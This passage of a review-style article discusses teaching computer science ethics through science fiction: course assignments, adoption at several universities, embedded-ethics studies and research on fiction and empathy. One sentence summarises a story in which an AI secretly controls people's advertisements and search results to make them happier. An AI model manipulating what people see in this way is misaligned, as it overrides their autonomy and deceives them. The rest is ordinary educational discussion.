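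Burton and colleagues point out that Aaron often wondered why people wanted information, but never whether he should provide it, until a request affected him personally. Discussions of privacy usually focus on the person whose secret comes out, but Burton and colleagues also draw attention to the harm that knowledge can do to the person who has it. When Aaron's mother finds out about the play he had kept secret, she loses some of his trust. Aaron is in a similar position, since he now has to sit through dinner half suspecting his father.

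The license plate is a good example to discuss with Helen Nissenbaum's "Privacy as Contextual Integrity", one of the three articles assigned that week. Nissenbaum argues that information should be shared in ways that fit the setting in which people revealed it. On her account, a driver who lets passersby see his plate has not agreed to let them report his movements to his wife for money. A student who thinks of privacy as keeping secrets may see nothing wrong with the request, because anyone on the street can read a license plate.

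The guide also suggests some more technical topics, such as who can see the requests and how someone might combine several harmless records into an invasive one. A class that would rather discuss systems than families could naturally start with these.

### One assignment under three theories

Each student writes about the story using one assigned theory. The assignment has five parts:

1. Summarize the central ethical problem in two to four sentences.
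2. Explain what is at stake, and why it matters in the theory's terms.
3. Identify which characters can take meaningful action, and what puts them in that position.
4. Describe what one of them does and what else they might have done, and say which the theory would recommend.
5. Describe the argument that the ending makes.

Burton and colleagues provide no model answers. The three sketches below are illustrations, not examples from the course, and a good student could disagree with any of them.

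**Utilitarianism.** The buyer and seller of a piece of information both expect to gain from the trade, but it can harm other people who have no say in it. The girls in the video lose their privacy, and Aaron's family could lose its peace of mind. With thousands or millions of users, these small harms add up. Aaron can act because he alone knows whose car it is. His decoy may stop Lucas, but it cannot stop every other user nearby or address his mother's suspicion. He could have talked to her instead. She has a real interest in knowing whether her husband is unfaithful, and a private conversation might give her an answer without involving strangers. The dinner suggests that people can get the information they paid for and still be worse off.

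**Deontology.** People on Tilly treat others as sources of information without their consent. Respect matters most, so the girls are wronged even if they never find out about the video. Aaron also breaks the rule he applies to himself, since he sells facts about strangers but guards facts about himself. He can act because he understands the request, whereas Lucas sees only a number. Aaron uses a decoy to protect his father, but in doing so he deceives and uses Lucas. A Kantian would prefer that he tell Lucas the truth and ask him to leave the request alone, even though Lucas might refuse. Lucas is right that people can get a lot by asking, but nobody in this family asks the person concerned. At the end, Aaron's mother has asked an app full of strangers what she has not asked her husband.

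**Virtue ethics.** The family is developing bad habits. Aaron has trained himself to be curious without considering whether he ought to be, and his mother is learning to investigate the people she loves instead of talking to them. Their honesty, courage and ability to trust one another are at stake. The mother is in the best position to act, since she posted both requests. She could have confronted her husband and waited for Aaron to tell her about the play. The first would have taken courage and the second patience, and she would have become better at both. Aaron's role in the play makes the ending sharper because the family members are also acting at dinner, but they are practicing deceit on each other rather than performing for an audience that knows they are pretending.

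The decoy is central to the first two answers and missing from the third. The play hardly matters to the utilitarian but explains the ending for the virtue ethicist. These differences illustrate reasonably well what Burton and colleagues mean by ethical description. The last part of the assignment, in which students describe Liu's argument in the language of the assigned theory, is more doubtful because Liu may not have been making a utilitarian or a Kantian argument. Students could learn to make any story fit any theory, unless the teacher also asks what the theory failed to explain.

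### What the teacher has to do

Burton and colleagues intend their materials for instructors with no background in ethics. The guides reduce the preparation, but teachers still need to read closely. They have to know the story well enough to bring up the right detail when a discussion becomes too simple, and the theories well enough to tell a Kantian description from a general complaint about broken rules. Burton and colleagues' own Kantian reading of "The Machine Stops" shows that this is not easy.

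Discussion groups also have to be small enough for people to talk. In *Teaching Computer Science Ethics using Science Fiction* (2026), a report by Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, Burton calls small-group discussion the "lab" of the Chicago course. She has found it more effective to assign 8 to 12 well-chosen pages of the textbook for a class than whole chapters, since many of her students are not prepared for conceptually difficult reading. Some of the stories contain graphic material, and in the same report an instructor at the University of Michigan-Flint recommends warning students before they read those stories at home.

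Burton also wants students to tolerate the discomfort of problems without perfect answers, so the teacher has to tolerate it too and end some classes without a conclusion. Goldsmith built this into her grading. Students brought a printed essay to class, wrote on it as the discussion changed their minds, and handed it in at the end. She graded both the essay and the notes. This rewards students for reconsidering, but the teacher has to judge how well they reconsidered, and a student who arrived with a good argument and heard no better one may have little to add.

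## How the approach was taken up and tested, 2019–2026

A year after the article came out, Burton was teaching ethics through science fiction in a course required for every computer science major at the University of Illinois at Chicago, according to Barber's *What Sci-Fi Can Teach Computer Science About Ethics* (Wired, 2019). Barber described Burton's goal for a room made up mostly of programmers as "defining the emotional stakes of technology". Goldsmith's first students in Kentucky had signed up partly to get credit for reading science fiction. A required course is a harder test of the method because it also reaches students who dislike fiction or ethics.

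ArtsJournal's *Using Science Fiction To Teach Computer Science Students Ethics* (2019) quotes Barber on the "long, tangled debate" over how to teach engineers ethics and whether it is worth teaching at all. MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had recently launched ethics courses, as people again questioned the morality of the big technology companies. Computing teachers had argued about this in print since at least 1996, when a computer science professor discussed it in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*. *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* begins its survey of earlier work with that letter.

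In 2020 Valerie Summet and Rebecca Bates published materials for teachers who could spare only one class period. Their paper, *Science Fiction as an Entry Point for Ethical Frameworks*, cites the 2018 article as one of several earlier experiments, including Bates's own 2011 course. It offers questions on three free stories. In one, Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please", an AI that wants more cat pictures tries to make people happier by controlling the advertisements and search results they see. Students first explain a quotation or summarize the plot, then consider the situation from one character's perspective, and finally judge the outcome.

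The questions never mention utilitarianism or deontology. This reverses the order of the Kentucky course, where students learned a theory before reading the story paired with it. Reversing it may be the only practical choice when there is a single hour, and the graded questions make students less likely to just retell the plot. Summet and Bates write that they used the stories "to positive effect", but they report no measurements. They list several tests that other teachers could use, including tests of students' moral judgment and of whether they notice ethical issues.

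In *Building an Argument for the Use of Science Fiction in HCI Education*, Jordan and Silva (2019) also cited the article as an example for teachers of human-computer interaction. They were more cautious about the evidence, writing that past research on science fiction in classrooms had produced mixed results and that in one class the assumptions in a film had led students to learn the wrong things.

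### The textbook

Two more authors, Cory Siler and Sara-Jo Swiatek, joined for the textbook, which MIT Press published in 2023. Siler was a doctoral student at Kentucky who had given guest lectures in the ethics class, and Swiatek has a doctorate in ethics and had taught computing ethics in Chicago. The book covers the three theories from the 2018 course and adds communitarianism, which starts from people's ties to their communities. It also covers, more briefly, responsibility ethics, feminist ethics and the capabilities approach, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. The authors told AIhub that it was important to them to go beyond "the traditional western 'big 3'". The capabilities approach, which includes Nussbaum's list, is somewhat at odds with the 2018 paper's attack on universal precepts.

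Much of the book is nonfiction. Chapters on knowledge and data, personhood and privacy, technology and society, and professional ethics follow the one on theories. The twelve stories are at the back, and notes in the chapters direct readers to them when a relevant theme comes up. The authors also refer readers to many case studies, so in practice they treat stories and cases as compatible.

Burton and colleagues promoted the book through tutorials at two computing conferences in early 2023. One was a three-hour online workshop on March 18, where they planned to have instructors discuss stories in small groups, apply different theories to the stories and work on their own syllabi.

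### Similar projects with other origins

Some well-known classroom projects resemble the Kentucky course but did not grow out of it. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder published one in the 2018 essay *Black Mirror, Light Mirror* in How We Get To Next. Fiesler wrote that the general idea was not new and referred readers to the article by Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, but the exercises were Fiesler's own. In the "Black Mirror Writers Room", students invent a story instead of reading one. Small groups take a current technology a step further, decide who might suffer and whose experience would make the best warning, and pitch the result as an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. The students then discuss how to prevent that future, and may plot a more hopeful "Light Mirror" episode.

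Klassen and Fiesler (2022), in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, interviewed twelve university instructors who had used this exercise or a similar one. All of them thought this kind of speculation was useful, and most described the exercise as fun. This is unsurprising, since they were recruited mainly from people who had publicly said they used it. Their criticisms are more informative. One instructor worried about asking a class to imagine secret police with facial recognition when some students might come from places where this already happens. Burton and colleagues value science fiction for the distance it provides, but a story may provide less distance for students who have lived in similar conditions.

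Another instructor, Morgan Ames, warned that people who speculate tend to rely on their own experience and imagine a user much like themselves. None of the specific student stories the instructors described involved race, and most of the instructors had few students of color. This is a reason to assign published stories as well, since they at least start from someone else's view of the world. Changing who takes part may also help. When Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) ran the exercise in design workshops that drew on Afrofuturism, participants used their episodes as allegories of injustice and imagined alternatives to existing systems.

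The Computing Ethics Narratives project began in April 2019, when Bowdoin College won a place in a $3.5 million competition to bring ethics into computing degrees. Its three leaders were Allison Cooper, who teaches literature and film, Fernando Nascimento, who works in digital studies, and Stacy Doore, a computer scientist (Bowdoin College, *Considering the “Why” and Not Just the “How” of Computer Science*, 2021). They built a searchable archive of stories and teaching units. The archive includes both fiction and nonfiction (Computing Ethics Narratives, *About the Team*), so the project does not depend on the claim that fiction teaches ethics better than real events do.

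Doore, Ogunyemi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Narratives to Teach Responsible Computing in the U.S. and Nigeria*, used the project's materials abroad and compared outcomes in the two countries. Their work bears on whether narrative teaching works in different countries, but it doesn't show whether Burton and colleagues' textbook is effective. By then, the 2018 article's criticism of courses built around professional codes had become fairly common. Doore, Trim and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing*, describe the whole field as having moved away from codes of conduct and risk management.

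### Six universities

*Teaching Computer Science Ethics using Science Fiction Across Multiple Institutions*, an experience report by Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of the textbook in use. Each of its six authors describes a course at their own university.

| University | Course | Students | Use of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Chicago | Required ethics course for computer science and data science majors | Up to 30 per section | Stories all semester, one for each theory; students lead discussions in the final month |
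| Kentucky | Ethics elective open to every department | 115, up from 45 | Theories for half the semester, stories throughout, group debates at the end |
| Tulane | Elective in history and computer science, mostly for other majors | 150 | Two weeks on "Here-and-Now" and part of one chapter |
| Michigan-Flint | Required ethics course for upper-year computing students, taught over Zoom | 35 | One class a week reading a story together, the next on the chapters |
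| Carleton (Canada) | Upper-year computer science elective | More than 60 | Theory chapters and stories, then student debates and projects |
| Simmons | First-year writing course for future engineers | 15 to 20 | Most of the book; each team keeps one theory all semester |

About 75 percent of Burton's students in Chicago reported feeling more empathy or compassion for other people by the end of the course. One wrote about imagining themselves in the main character's position, then learning to do the same with people in their own life. Many others credited classmates who had noticed things in the stories that they would have missed themselves. The figure comes from course evaluations and final reflections, and some students may have written what they thought a teacher who cares about compassion would like to read. Even sincere people are not very good at judging how much they have changed.

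A few students in Chicago complained that the course was "too much like an English class", and some found both the textbook and the stories too hard to read. Many of them are not native speakers of English. Burton concludes that the materials are less suitable for universities with large international populations. This is a drawback of the method, because a half-page case study is much easier for weak readers.

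At Kentucky, the problem was that many students opened the e-book only for the stories, which they needed for their assignments, even though the library had bought a license that let them read it for free. One student called the stories the most helpful way to digest the theories, while another did not understand many of the readings or how they related to computer science. Enrollment grew from 45 to 115 students, but this is weak evidence of the course's appeal because the department had started a certificate in artificial intelligence that requires an ethics class.

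At Flint, Matthew Spradling avoids the problem by reading the story with the class. He also has students restate a partner's position and check that they have understood it before criticizing it. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei wanted graduates to be able to do something similar with colleagues who disagree with them. Spradling wants students warned about graphic scenes, and the class skipped some of them, though he thinks that avoiding such material altogether can weaken a story's message. He gives no ratings or other results.

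The two highest numbers in the report are hard to credit to the textbook. Tulane's students rated the course materials and worksheets 4.6 out of 5 for helping them learn, and 35 of the 98 who filled in the evaluation praised the readings and worksheets in their comments. But the book took up only two weeks of the course, which also used a popular history of computing, so it is unclear which readings they meant. Nicholas Mattei observed that students learned to analyze who a technology affects, where they might otherwise have said only "this is bad" or "that isn't fair".

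Alan Tsang built Carleton's course on early drafts of the book in 2020. He still uses the theory chapters and the stories, but he replaced much of the material on technology and society with more technical topics. Students also play assigned roles from the stories and hold structured debates. The course's average rating was 4.73 out of 5, which any of these choices, or Tsang's teaching, could explain. Tsang says some students went on to research projects or academic careers because of the course, which is the closest thing in the report to evidence of a lasting effect.

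### The missing answers

The students at Simmons were the least satisfied. They valued the discussions, which they led themselves, and said that working with one theory gave them a deeper view of ethical issues. But they gave the short stories mixed reviews, and much of the class wanted a system that would determine what is right and wrong. Ten years earlier, in 2016, Burton and colleagues had reported this complaint from only one evaluation form.

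Burton would probably reply that students need to get used to this discomfort. Their age may also matter. Summet and Bates cite an older comparison of engineering ethics courses in which the students' year made more difference than the type of course, and the juniors and seniors were the ones who improved in ethical reasoning. The Simmons students were in their first year, while most other courses in the report mainly enroll older students.

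However, the complaint has some merit. Simmons has a strong social justice mission, and its students were sometimes annoyed when a story contrived a gray area. An author can always arrange the plot so that every choice is bad, and a course that uses only such plots could wrongly teach students that all ethical questions are evenly balanced. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, did not need a story to see that the test-cheating software was wrong. A teacher could answer the complaint without prescribing an ethical system by including a few cases in which the class can reach a firm conclusion and explain it.

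### Compared with short ethics modules

The six accounts show that teachers can adapt the book to very different courses, but they are much weaker evidence that students learn more ethics from it. All six instructors assessed their own courses, and three of them wrote the book. They used different measures, mostly what students said about themselves or the class. None followed students into their jobs or compared the course with one that used ordinary case studies. The accounts include the complaints, which makes the rest more believable, but teachers who had tried the book and given up on it would presumably not have joined the project.

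Researchers have more carefully tested a rival approach, "embedded ethics", in which teachers add short ethics modules to ordinary technical courses. In a 2022 study, Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto put two modules on pandemic contact tracing into a second programming course. Students had to argue for the interests of an assigned group, such as health professionals or people who cared most about privacy. According to Somerset's *Notes on: 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, the researchers surveyed, before and after, 217 students who took the modules and 624 in another course who did not, asking about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them.

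Both groups started at about 28 points out of 42. Scores rose to 32.39 among students who took the modules and stayed at 28.21 among the others, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial for two lessons. But the researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, and the comparison group had more women and more students whose parents had not been to college.

The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarizes two later studies from the same team. In 2023 the team found that more modules were not necessarily better, and that a modest number spread over a degree might be enough to sustain students' attitudes and confidence. In 2024 it asked whether students recognized ethical issues during work placements and whether the modules had helped them do so. The results suggested that the modules had helped, though the team wanted further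 assessment. Nobody has published comparable evidence about graduates of the science fiction courses.

A study at Northeastern University in fall 2021 found results similar to Toronto's. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues registered its design in advance and reported it in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. Their modules lasted no more than two class periods and ran in seven sections of five technical courses, with 462 students enrolled at the start. The modules challenged common beliefs, such as that technologies are neutral tools or that the law settles every moral question. Students' attitudes improved, and they felt better prepared for ethical issues at work.

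These studies mostly measure attitudes and confidence rather than skill. A student can become more confident without getting better at spotting an ethical problem. Burton's course might even score badly on these measures, because it tries to show students that hard cases are harder than they thought. The evidence for embedded modules is stronger, but it does not show that they teach ethical reasoning better than stories do. It does make a whole semester on the subject somewhat harder to justify, since two lessons seem to produce a measurable change.

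### Does fiction make people more empathetic?

Psychologists have studied for years whether reading fiction increases empathy, as was reported in Chicago. In several experiments, people did better on tests of understanding others immediately after reading a literary story, but not after reading nonfiction. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 studies and found a small positive effect.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 104 people to read a whole book over seven days, and tested them before, after and a week later. Social and moral understanding developed no differently in those who read narrative fiction than in those who read something else. In *The impact of fiction reading* (2023), fiction readers did no better on any social measure than people who read nonfiction or gave up reading for pleasure. The nonfiction readers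 showed more empathy than those who did not read. The sample was modest, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

In *Cognitive effects and correlates of reading fiction* (2024), Wimmer, Currie and colleagues pooled 371 results from 70 experiments. On average, reading fiction improved scores by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21). The typical fiction reader would therefore score higher than about 56 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if fiction had no effect. The benefit was clear only for empathy and for working out what other people think, and it was smaller when the comparison group read nonfiction than when it read nothing. The comparison with nonfiction matters more to a teacher, who would otherwise assign a case study or an article.

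In a newer review, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, Chang (2026) describes the research as spotty and frequently contradictory. Chang found 21 suitable studies, but only 12 reported enough statistics to be combined. The combined results include correlations, which cannot show whether fiction makes people empathetic or empathetic people choose to read fiction.

An effect of 0.14 is hard to reconcile with a course in which three quarters of the students say they have become more compassionate. The students may overestimate the change, or the course may do more than reading alone. The experiments typically tested people who read by themselves, while Burton's students spent a semester writing about stories and interpreting them together. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute what the students reported.

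An older result should still concern anyone who makes such a course compulsory. In *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?* (2013), Bal and Veltkamp measured readers' empathy over a week in two experiments. Empathy fell in both among readers who had not become emotionally absorbed in a story, and rose in one among those who had. Two experiments are limited evidence, but students who struggle with a story's language, as some do in Chicago, are probably the least likely to become absorbed in it. Reading it together in class, as Spradling does at Flint, might help them.
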